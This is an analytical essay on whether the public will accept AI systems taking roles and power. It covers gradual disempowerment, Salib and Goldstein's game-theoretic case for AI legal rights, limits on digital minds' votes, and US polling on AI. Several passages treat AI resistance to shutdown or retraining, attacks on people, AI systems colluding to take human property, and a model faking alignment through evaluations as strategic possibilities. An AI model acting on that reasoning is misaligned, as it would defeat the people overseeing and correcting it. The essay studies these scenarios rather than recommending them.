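By the forecasting definition, people accept an AI system if they do nothing to remove it. A woman who is left with an AI adviser when her bank closes its last branch therefore accepts it by doing nothing, even if nobody asked her and every other bank did the same. Critics consider this kind of acceptance worthless. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent, and Teslo doesn't see when most of humanity would get to agree to a handover.

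Their complaint is about legitimacy, but the lack of consent also affects the forecast. The woman's behaviour shows only what she does when refusing is hard. If a political party promised to make banks keep human staff, she could easily vote for it. So if people accept AI systems without choosing to, that acceptance may be easy to reverse as long as elections work.

The definition of acceptance stops making sense once people can no longer act. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state whose AI systems predict unrest and prevent it. A lack of protest in such a state would not be evidence that its people accepted anything. The yielding view therefore predicts something like acceptance while people tolerate AI in roles and delegate decisions to it, but only powerlessness if they permanently cede final authority.

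### Where someone could interrupt the process

The earliest opportunity to prevent a handover of power to AI comes before anyone builds the most powerful systems. Mowshowitz recommends only one alternative to a handover, not building superintelligent AI, because he thinks the others are either worse or too unstable to last. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* favours limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A legislature could make such a limit binding in its own country, but it would still need an agreement with other countries.

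As firms adopt AI, governments could also tax automated work as heavily as human work, which would remove one artificial reason to replace people. To intervene well, regulators would need figures that nobody collects properly yet. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. Mowshowitz notes that the safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to get reports on how much of their work AI companies have automated.

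Courts have a narrower role. A judge might rule that a prison sentence or a refused benefit needs a human official who can explain it and answer for it. But judges must wait for someone to bring a case, and a translator whose clients switch to software usually has no legal claim. Courts are therefore better placed to keep people involved in government than in the economy.

Help that arrives after people have lost their jobs is likely to do the least to preserve their influence, because payments would prevent destitution but wouldn't restore bargaining power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to widespread use, then to unemployment, and finally to people being unable to afford to live. It places much of the risk management downstream, in controlling how AI enters society and meeting people's needs.

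Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. But their account of the state suggests that voters should start with laws that keep humans in the police, the army and the civil service. A government that still depends on those people has some reason to pass such laws, and would have much less reason once it could manage without them.

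## The case that acceptance can be negotiated

The third view is that people and AI systems could make a deal that leaves both better off than fighting would. The most detailed proposal would have people grant AI systems legal standing, the third degree of acceptance, but go no further.

### Why hostility is the default

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) make that proposal for AI systems that plan ahead, have some goals people don't share, and are strong enough that either side might win a fight. They exclude weaker systems because people can control them. They also exclude systems so strong that people could neither hurt them nor offer them anything, because no law would make a difference.

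Under present law, an AI system is property. If a company's system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will switch the old system off, as software firms do with old products. A system that plans ahead has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue any goal once it is off. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will help the company, which gives the system a reason to act against them too. The shutdown benefits the company but exposes everyone to the danger of retaliation.

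Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can attack, meaning try to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own aims. Switching a system off or retraining it counts as an attack by people. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters:

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
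| **AI ignores** | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people expect the AI to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If they expect it to leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the assumption that striking first is much better than being struck. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

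Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, since it already expects to lose everything. Protecting it from the worst treatment helps only sometimes. Suppose the law forbids people to delete AI systems but still lets owners put them to work. If an obedient AI then gets 1,500 and its owners get 3,500, the AI does better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it. But this peace is fragile, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough to satisfy both. People also give something up with each such right, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

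### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein want people and AI systems to make small, ordinary bargains, because the winner of a war could abolish any court meant to enforce a contract not to attack. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't provide it. To do this, it would need three rights that companies already have: the right to make contracts; property rights, so that people couldn't confiscate its earnings; and the right to sue over deliberate damage, so that they couldn't extract better terms by threatening to destroy it.

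In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends trading for good. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack. A side that expects trade to last that long does better by not attacking.

The calculation doesn't discount later gains, or count them for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein think that discounting would generally just mean more trades, but this is true only of very patient traders. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. A side that trades every day could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades once a year could discount it by only about 0.06%. The trades therefore have to be frequent, or worth much more than 3.

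Trust also matters, because an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should keep the peace only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will, but if trade is worth 10,000, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains possible under their solution, but hope that large gains from trade and clear legal rights will prevent it.

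They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In a randomised trial by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This gives some support to the third view, since it suggests that a small personal stake can change what ordinary voters will accept. But the result may not carry over to AI systems, because Israelis and Palestinians had been neighbours for generations and neither population could double in a month, as the number of AI systems might.

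### Whether people would grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein expect trading rights for AI systems to be easier to win than welfare protections. People have rarely granted expensive rights out of kindness, as factory farming shows, whereas they would profit from trade. The little evidence on this suggests the opposite. Participants in the experiment that Anthis and colleagues describe accepted protecting AI systems from cruelty but not letting them enter contracts, the right this proposal relies on most. They might have answered differently if a contract with an AI system had been the only way to get a cancer drug.

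In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) supports much the same plan but concedes that the public would probably dislike it very much at first. He nonetheless predicted, in a forum post about *AI Rights for Human Safety*, that people probably will grant such rights. He argues that an AI system that expects people to delete it for having the wrong goals has a reason to hide them, and people then have to devote more and more resources to detecting the deception. If it could own property, it could pursue its goals openly. His example is a system of roughly human ability whose only goal is to make paperclips. Theft might get it shut down, so it would make more paperclips by earning money and buying wire.

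Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this only changes which rules the AI has a reason to break. A system that is allowed to own property can make more paperclips than one that isn't, but it might make even more if it could also start a pandemic without anyone finding out, since machines don't get ill and some of them would benefit from the upheaval. Barnett answers that most goals give a system no strong reason to harm people if the law is well designed, and that people with very different aims mostly live together peacefully. Byrnes attributes this peace to a strong human desire to fit in, which he doesn't expect powerful AI systems to have. So the dispute is partly about why people obey the law. If they do so mainly because it benefits them, Barnett's plan has a fair chance, though it would still need good policing.

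### What people could sell

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to offer AI systems. People could offer land and raw materials at first, but they can sell those only once. After that they would have to sell their labour, and AI systems might do all work better than they do.

Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers instead of using chips to control robots. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, its best choice might be to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

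Even when trade continues, wages may be too low to live on. Comparative advantage implies that Alice will offer Betty some price, but that price could be a dollar. Shulman and Bostrom, drawing on work by the economist Robin Hanson and others, warn that cheap copying of AI systems could push wages down towards the cost of keeping a machine running. People with land or shares could manage on such wages, but people with only their labour to sell could not, and would have little reason to support the deal.

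In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that as factories became more productive in the twentieth century, manufacturing's share of the economy shrank, while work that people still had to do slowly, by hand or in person, took a larger share. This could happen again, but only if buyers still wanted a human nurse or teacher when a machine was cheaper.

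### A smaller share of a larger economy

In later work, Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would also make people richer. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of that work, compares company-owned AI systems to serfs and slaves. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, and their owners may keep them from the jobs where they would be most useful. The essay cites an estimate that Russia's GDP rose by nearly 18% after it abolished serfdom.

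The comparison with serfdom is weaker than it looks, because developers may be able to train AI systems to want to work, which landowners couldn't do with serfs. If developers can build systems that work hard without pay, freeing those systems may add little growth. The essay assumes that developers can't fully train AI systems this way, and it gives reasons to think that surveillance and threats would be poor substitutes for wages.

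Its case to the public is that AI systems might take half of everything, but faster growth would eventually more than double the total. Suppose the economy grows by 5% a year if companies own AI labour and by 6% if AI systems work for themselves, and the AI systems take half from the start. People are then worse off for about 73 years. If the rights add three percentage points to growth instead of one, they are still worse off for about 25 years. Taxes on rich AI systems, which the essay recommends, could shorten that period. But many voters would die before they gained from the deal, and AI companies would lose from it immediately unless they got a share of their systems' earnings, as the essay also suggests. It notes that slaveholders kept slavery going for a long time because it made them rich, even though it made most other people poorer.

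### When one party can copy itself

Contracts and property might be enough for a single AI system. Voting and welfare are harder to extend, because both are given out per individual and AI systems can multiply.

Suppose a town of 10,000 adults gives the vote to one digital mind, which copies itself once a month, as does every copy. After 14 months there are 16,384 digital minds, enough to outvote all the human residents. If the town had been paying each adult $20,000 a year out of a fixed budget of $200 million, an equal payment to every human and digital mind would now be about $7,600, and a month later about $4,700. A digital mind that costs $500 a year to run could live well on that, but most of the human residents could not. Paying by need would be worse for people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the money goes wherever it buys the most life, it might give a digital mind another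 year instead of a human another day.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that copies could share their creator's vote, so that all 16,384 would have one vote between them. Anyone who wanted to create a new mind might need a permit from a fixed quota, or might have to deposit enough money to support it. They defend these limits by imagining people who could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would surely restrict reproduction then, so restricting it for digital minds need not be prejudice. The rules would have to define a copy, though, because an owner could retrain each one slightly and claim thousands of separate votes in the town.

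*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom's paper conflates two reasons why digital minds might have strong claims. Each might get more well-being from a given sum than a human does, or there might be a great many of them. The difference matters for the compromise because limits on copying address only the second reason. A single mind that could benefit from money a million times as much as its neighbours would still have a strong claim to the town's budget.

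Shulman and Bostrom are more optimistic about dividing wealth. They consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who cared only about total well-being would find this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger.

This estimate leaves out rank. Suppose the economy grows a millionfold, so that 0.01% of it is a hundred times what people have today. That adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the satisfaction formula from the case for refusal. Someone in the middle of the human ranking who ends up below almost everyone loses 0.5w, where w is the weight on rank. That person should accept gladly if w is 3, which makes the loss 1.5, but refuse if w is 14, which makes it 7. Barnett also considers a loss of rank. His *The moral argument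 for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) describes a "peaceful human disempowerment" in which people lose much of their relative wealth, prestige and authority but live alongside AI systems without violence.

### The commitment problem

The town's residents would also have to believe that the terms will last. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which people and an AI could fight over some resources. A war would destroy 20% of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40%. Any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better than war. If the AI's chance of winning later rises to 90%, people can expect only 8% from a war, so the AI can offer them 9% and they should take it. Both sides still do better than they would in a war, but people get much less than they could have had earlier.

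The political scientist James Fearon analysed this difficulty in a 1995 article on why rational states go to war. Salib and Goldstein use the same difficulty to explain why a strong party may attack a rising one. An example with invented numbers shows how it could make people refuse an AI rival. The example has two periods, each with a prize of 1. People are stronger in the first period, and the AI is stronger in the second.

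| What people do | Now | Later | Total for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the rival out | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Make peace, on the best terms they can get | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Shutting the AI out wastes 0.3 in each period, for example by forgoing medicines that only the AI could have developed. People still shut it out, because under peace the AI can give them at most the whole prize now and will leave them only 0.3 once it is stronger.

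Peace produces 2.0 in total and shutting the AI out produces 1.4, so some ways of dividing the 2.0 would leave both sides better off. If the AI left people 0.5 in the later period, they would have 1.5 in total, and the AI would have 0.5 instead of nothing. The AI could offer this sincerely, but in the later period it could still take 0.7, and people would have no way to make it settle for less.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap because it benefits both sides, but in the example peace also benefits both sides and people still refuse it. Trade would have to make the later prize grow enough for people to accept peace. If the prize grew from 1 to 1.5 and people still got 30% of it, they would get 0.45 later and 1.45 in total, so they would accept. Any growth of more than a third would be enough, provided that people who shut the rival out didn't grow richer as well.

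Impatient people might accept even without growth. Anyone who values the later period at less than three-quarters of the present one does better by making peace. A minister who faces an election next year could easily be that impatient. So a government might accept the bargain that far-sighted people would refuse, and slowly surrender in the way the yielding view predicts.

### Ways to make the promise hold

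One reply is to grant rights gradually. Salib and Goldstein would start before AI systems are dangerous, because giving up free labour is a sacrifice that would show people mean to cooperate. This reassures the AI about people, but in the example people need reassurance about the AI. The duties that come with the rights would help more with this. The law could forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it could require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would also deny them the right to reproduce freely or keep their affairs private. The deal would work if such rules kept people strong enough to secure more than 0.4 in the later period.

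But someone has to enforce the rules, and that gets harder as AI systems gain an advantage over people. Salib and Goldstein expect people to unite and cancel the rights if AI systems do something terrible. That may happen after a failed coup, but gradual disempowerment might never produce an event frightening enough to unite people.

Another reply is that AI systems would come to depend on the same institutions as people. AI systems that trade with one another need reliable courts and secure property, and a court that let them seize people's houses might later let a rival seize their data centres. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote, yet few governments tax them into ruin, because the country would lose their business. People who had lost most of their influence might be safe for the same reason.

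Shared courts haven't always protected a group's property. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign lenders couldn't recover their loans from imprisoned merchants, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. Portugal's trade suffered, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it. In an exchange with Barnett, Byrnes thinks that selfish AI systems could deliberately do something similar, agreeing to take everything people own while respecting one another's property. Shared courts therefore protect people only while AI systems either can't coordinate against them or still need something from them.

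People could also make AI systems worse off if they betray people. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked, which would hurt the AI systems much more than it would hurt people. Even an unreliable off-switch would help, because the AI would have to allow for the chance that it worked. In the example, the threat would have to make the AI better off leaving people 0.4 or more than taking its 0.7. This seems promising for as long as people can keep such a system out of the AI's reach.

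Finally, developers might build AI systems that keep their promises. Shulman and Bostrom suggest building digital minds so that a large majority want to protect human rights and would design their successors to want the same. This would solve the problem completely, since the AI would leave people 0.5 just because it had promised to.

People would still need a way to check that the AI was like this. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a version of Claude with a hidden goal, and the system reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. Byrnes argues that if developers can make AI systems that don't want to break the rules, they can presumably also make systems that don't want property, and then people have no need to bargain. Developers may turn out to be able to instil honesty but not a full set of human values.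 The third view is most likely to be right in that case, but nobody has shown that AI development will lead to it.

### The injustice of leaving AI systems out

The argument so far doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings. But if some of them have interests like a human's, many of the terms that would reassure people start to look like oppression. These AI systems would have a small fraction of a vote or none, they would need permission to reproduce, officials could inspect their affairs, and someone else would have chosen their desires. Salib and Goldstein say that they are asking only what would keep people safe, and that AI welfare may eventually matter too.

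Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over such minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A detailed computer copy of a human brain would be the clearest case. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* adds that protecting such beings from harm wouldn't be enough, because adults also need the freedom to pursue their own interests.

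Making AI systems safe could wrong them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Before releasing her, the company confines her, watches her, secretly tests her in virtual worlds and alters her goals. Doing any of this to a person would be a serious wrong. Bradley and Saad think developers should delay creating such a system until they know how to align it ethically, which they don't claim is impossible. People who want to refuse AI rivals could support the delay for their own reasons.

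Shulman and Bostrom's test, which asks whether a rule would be fair to humans with the same powers, helps in judging the terms. People who could duplicate themselves could hardly complain about sharing one vote with their duplicates, but they could complain about having no vote. Designing AIs to be content is harder to judge. Many people would object to parents who designed a child to be loyal to them. But a programmer has to give a digital mind some desires, and Shulman and Bostrom think it may be reasonable to choose ones that let both humans and digital minds live well.

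The objection is about what people ought to accept, but it also affects what they would keep accepting. People who had the vote have several times extended it to those who didn't, partly because they came to see the exclusion as wrong. If AI systems came to seem enough like Emma, some voters would campaign on their behalf, and the limits that made the deal acceptable might not last.

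## What Americans say in polls

Americans have so far become less sympathetic to AI systems. Compared with 2021, more people expect AI to do harm, and fewer think that an AI system with feelings would deserve respect or legal rights.

### Respect without rights

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, tracks these views through its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In late 2021, spring 2023, late 2024, November 2025 and November 2026, the institute asked a new sample of between 1,099 and 1,344 adults how much they agreed with a series of statements. The table compares the 2021 and 2026 results. The 2026 figures come from the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) and Gault's *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate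 It* (2026).

| Statement | Agreed in 2021 | Agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be subservient to humans | 80% | 85% |
| I support a worldwide ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 69% |
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 75% | 64% |
| I support welfare standards for sentient AI | 59% | 51% |
| Sentient AI belongs in the moral circle (those whose interests count) | 48% | 37% |
| I support legal rights for sentient AI | 37% | 31% |

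Every change in the table is bigger than the three or four points that chance alone could easily produce in samples of this size. Support for legal rights held steady at first, at 38% in 2023 according to Anthis and colleagues, and fell later. Support for a ban has climbed more evenly. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) puts it at 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The share of people who think sentient machines will harm humans rose from 69% to more than 82% over the five years, according to Gault.

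Americans' views on AI changed little after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports 93 comparisons between the survey waves before and after the release, only nine of which showed statistically significant changes. People felt more threatened and thought AI systems were better at analytical thinking, but their views on how to treat sentient AI hardly changed.

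The share of Americans who think that some existing AI is sentient rose between 2021 and 2023 but has since fallen to about 17%, close to the 18% recorded in 2021. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so capability alone doesn't seem to make people see them as sentient. Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the institute, told Gault that opinions may still change as people get to know individual systems. He also expects a growing divide between people who care about AI systems and people who flatly oppose them.

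Many people would grant sentient AI respect but not rights. If 64% support respect and only 31% support rights, at least a third of the public must support respect without rights. By the same arithmetic, about half or more want AI to be both respected and subservient. People often think about animals in a similar way. Someone can believe it is wrong to beat a horse without believing the horse should own property. However, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports that people in the 2021 wave gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment than to sentient AI.

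Most people are willing to treat AI with respect, which requires little sacrifice, but support for giving it legal rights started low and has fallen. This is a problem for the view that people and AI can negotiate, because Salib and Goldstein's plan depends on contracts, property and the right to sue.

Fear of AI may not be the reason people want it to be subservient. In 2021, people who felt more threatened by AI were also more likely to want it subservient. But *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a one-off supplement to the main survey, found no clear link between wanting subservience and either fear of AI or concern for it, though a link is hard to detect when four in five people give the same answer. If the later result is right, many people who don't fear AI still want it under human command, and making it safer wouldn't change their minds.

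### Futures in which AI goes well

Fear of a catastrophe could still explain much of the support for a ban. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures without a catastrophe in which AI companies achieve what they hope for. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 72% opposed legal rights for AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 65% opposed a world without work, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

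The result on rights is nearly the same as in AIMS, a separate pollster's survey in which 69% of people with an opinion did not support legal rights for sentient AI. Telling people that the AI had feelings seems to have made little difference.

More people opposed legal rights for AI than opposed a world run by superintelligent AI, which is odd because legal rights would be easier to undo. Perhaps people think of rights as benefiting the AI, and of a superintelligent government as something that might benefit them. The wording also matters. When asked how they viewed an AI-run future, 67% were negative, eight points more than the share who rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

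Only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, so at least 14% of respondents opposed letting such systems govern but didn't oppose their existence.

Teslo concludes that the public rejects AI even when it goes right, which would support the argument from self-rule. But respondents may not have believed that AI could go right. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 22% of Americans agreed that generative AI systems make the right decisions without human supervision, and 20% agreed that they can tell right from wrong. YouGov (2026) found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% had little or no trust in it. People with these doubts may imagine that a world run by AI would be run badly.

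A pollster could separate the two objections with an experiment. Half the respondents would read about a town where an AI system had set the budget for twenty years and residents of every party agreed that it had done better than the old council. The other half would read about a town where the system's record was mixed. If opposition was nearly as high in the first group as in the second, it would be about self-rule. If it was much lower, public opposition might fade as AI systems built good records.

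Only 20% of respondents welcomed a world without work, while 65% opposed it and 15% were unsure. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win people over with payments. Teslo notes that slightly more people, 23%, told the pollster Pew that they wanted the United States to take over Greenland. Some opponents of a world without work may value work for its own sake or for the status it gives them. Others may doubt that anyone would pay them to stay at home, and a guaranteed income might satisfy this second group.

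Blue Rose also found that 58% would press a button to stop AI from advancing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results may be compatible, since someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might well press the button if the only other choice were to leave it alone. Legislatures can slow AI without stopping it, so the CBS result is probably the better guide to which laws voters would support.

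The Heartland Institute's *41% of Young Voters Support Giving Artificial Intelligence Sweeping Government Powers* (2025) provides the clearest evidence on the other side. The institute, a free-market think tank, surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 with the polling company Rasmussen Reports. It found that 41% would support giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions. Support was 54% among those aged 25 to 29 and 55% among conservatives. The Christian Post gives a margin of error of three points, so sampling error can't explain a minority this large.

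This is closer to the Blue Rose result than it looks. If 59% of adults reject a world run by superintelligent AI, then 41% either accept it or aren't sure. Some young voters may also have been comparing the AI system with their current politicians. A voter who thinks Congress is corrupt could prefer a machine to Congress but prefer an honest legislature to both. The poll is still a warning to anyone who expects people to refuse AI rule, because that view is harder to defend if people would hand power to AI as a way of punishing the humans who hold it now.

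### Control by humans, and by which humans

In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could rate every goal as important, but only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

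The phrase "human control" does not specify which humans are in control. A company that runs its AI systems strictly for its own profit has them under human control, and many Americans would object to that too. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 74% of adults were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, twice the 37% who were concerned that it would end the human race.

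The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same order of concerns eighteen months later. It found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The rise from 37% to 73% does not reliably measure change, because different pollsters asked different questions. Fear of AI itself still seems likely to have grown, which would fit the AIMS trend.

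So some of the apparent opposition to AI rivals is opposition to their owners. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 41.5% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do. Someone who believes this would expect a world run by AI to be controlled by whoever gives the AI its orders, and would naturally ask who that would be. Taxes on AI companies, or public shares in them, might win over some of these people.

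### Party, age, sex and use

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows the best comparison between groups. The centre, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. It used a probability-based panel, for which the pollster invites people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. The table shows the summer results. "Heavy users" had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and "light users" had used it less often.

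| Group | AI's impact on the US will be positive | AI's impact on the US will be negative | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Oppose new data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 39% | 68% | 61% |
| Democrats | 15% | 41% | 80% | 69% |
| Independents | 11% | 46% | 61% | 53% |
| Republicans | 22% | 36% | 58% | 54% |
| Aged 18–29 | 11% | 47% | 74% | 70% |
| Aged 30–49 | 21% | 42% | 64% | 60% |
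| Aged 50–64 | 14% | 40% | 67% | 58% |
| Aged 65 and over | 21% | 30% | 70% | 57% |
| Non-users | 9% | 54% | 71% | 64% |
| Light users | 14% | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| Heavy users | 29% | 29% | 63% | 60% |

The smaller groups have wide margins of error, roughly nine points for people under 30 and ten for independents, so small differences between rows mean little.

Democrats favor AI regulation more than Republicans do, but most Republicans also want more of it, and only 9% think the government has done too much. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, while most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. A politician who proposed limits on AI could therefore find supporters in both parties, as the backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* hoped.

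Republicans are also more hopeful than Democrats about AI in government. In Annenberg's spring survey, 31% of Republicans expected AI to make government services more effective and 26% expected it to make them less effective, compared with 18% and 37% of Democrats. This fits the Heartland finding that young conservatives were unusually willing to let AI make policy. Conservatives who distrust officials may be more able than Democrats to imagine AI doing those officials' work.

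Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI, which counts against the idea that people will accept AI rivals once a generation has grown up with them. In the Annenberg survey, 69% of people under 30 expected AI to be bad for employment, compared with 50% of those aged 65 and over. But in the spring, 29% of people under 30 feared losing work or hours to AI themselves, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. Young adults' pessimism seems to be more about the country than about their own jobs. It is also hard to reconcile with the Heartland poll, in which young voters were quite willing to be governed by AI. They may expect AI to do harm but think politicians are doing more, or many may have answered the Heartland question without much thought.

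Annenberg's tables do not break down answers by sex. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that gender was one of the most consistent predictors of attitudes to AI, along with age, politics, religion and exposure to stories about AI.

People who use AI a lot think better of it than non-users do. Heavy users split evenly on whether it would be good or bad for the country, while six times as many non-users expected harm as expected benefit. In the spring survey, 72% of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Some of this difference must be because people who like AI choose to use it. A line in Gault's article says that people dislike AI more as they interact with it more. This describes a trend over time and is consistent with these figures, because the country as a whole can grow more hostile while heavy users remain less hostile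 than everyone else.

People who like AI more aren't much less willing to restrict it. Nearly two-thirds of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 60% opposed a data centre in their area, the same as among light users. Heavy users were also about as likely as non-users to expect a negative effect on jobs (57% and 58%). This supports the suggestion of Anthis and colleagues that people may vote to restrict products they use all the time. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* similarly reports that the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose to 72%, from 50% in November 2024, but that people were far less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them.

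### How wording changes the answers

Most AIMS questions ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Pollsters can detect this agreement bias by reversing a statement. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when the statement was reversed, 37% said they opposed such regulation. Those figures add up to 108%, which would be impossible if everyone had answered consistently.

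A simple model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a share b of people agree with either version, and a share s of everyone else really supports the regulation. Then

b + (1 − b)s = 0.71

b + (1 − b)(1 − s) = 0.37

Adding the two equations gives 1 + b = 1.08, so 8% of people agree automatically (b) and real support (s) is about 68%, only three points below the headline figure. The same correction would reduce support for a ban on sentient AI from 69% to 66%, and support for legal rights from 31% to 25%. Agreement bias could explain the majority for a ban only if it were much stronger on that question, because nearly four in ten people would have to agree automatically for real support to be evenly split.

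The surrounding questions may matter more. The main AIMS survey presents AI mostly as a moral issue, while the 2023 supplement presented it mostly as a matter of risk and safety. That year, 62% supported a ban on sentient AI in the main survey, compared with about 70% in the supplement, which went to a different sample within a few weeks. That is why Anthis and colleagues could report 69% for 2023, a level the main survey didn't reach until 2026. The eight-point gap between the two surveys equals most of the main survey's rise over five years. The five-year trend should still be reliable because each wave used nearly the same questionnaire, but the exact size of the majority in any one year is less reliable.

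A single word can also change how people answer. In 2021, 59% of people supported welfare standards for sentient AI. The supplement left out the word "sentient", and 43% supported welfare standards for AI. The different setting could account for some of that gap, but people could reasonably care less about the welfare of something that may have no feelings.

AIMS also leaves people who chose "no opinion" out of its percentages. If a fifth of respondents had chosen it on the question about a ban, the 69% in favour would be only 55% of all respondents. A referendum campaign could persuade those people to vote either way.

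### Questions about things that don't exist

Many people have opinions about sentient AI without having settled beliefs about it. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it wasn't, and 40% weren't sure. Yet 66% of those with an opinion on banning it supported a ban. Many of them must have doubted that sentient AI would ever exist. They lose nothing by supporting a ban, and might reconsider if it meant shutting down a system they relied on.

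Small changes to a hypothetical question can also lead people to express quite different beliefs. When Pauketat and colleagues asked people in 2021 whether sentient AI was possible, the answers were divided between yes, no and not sure. But when asked how many years away it was, most of those who didn't rule it out gave a date within twenty years. Asking for a number encourages people to give one even if they have never thought about the question.

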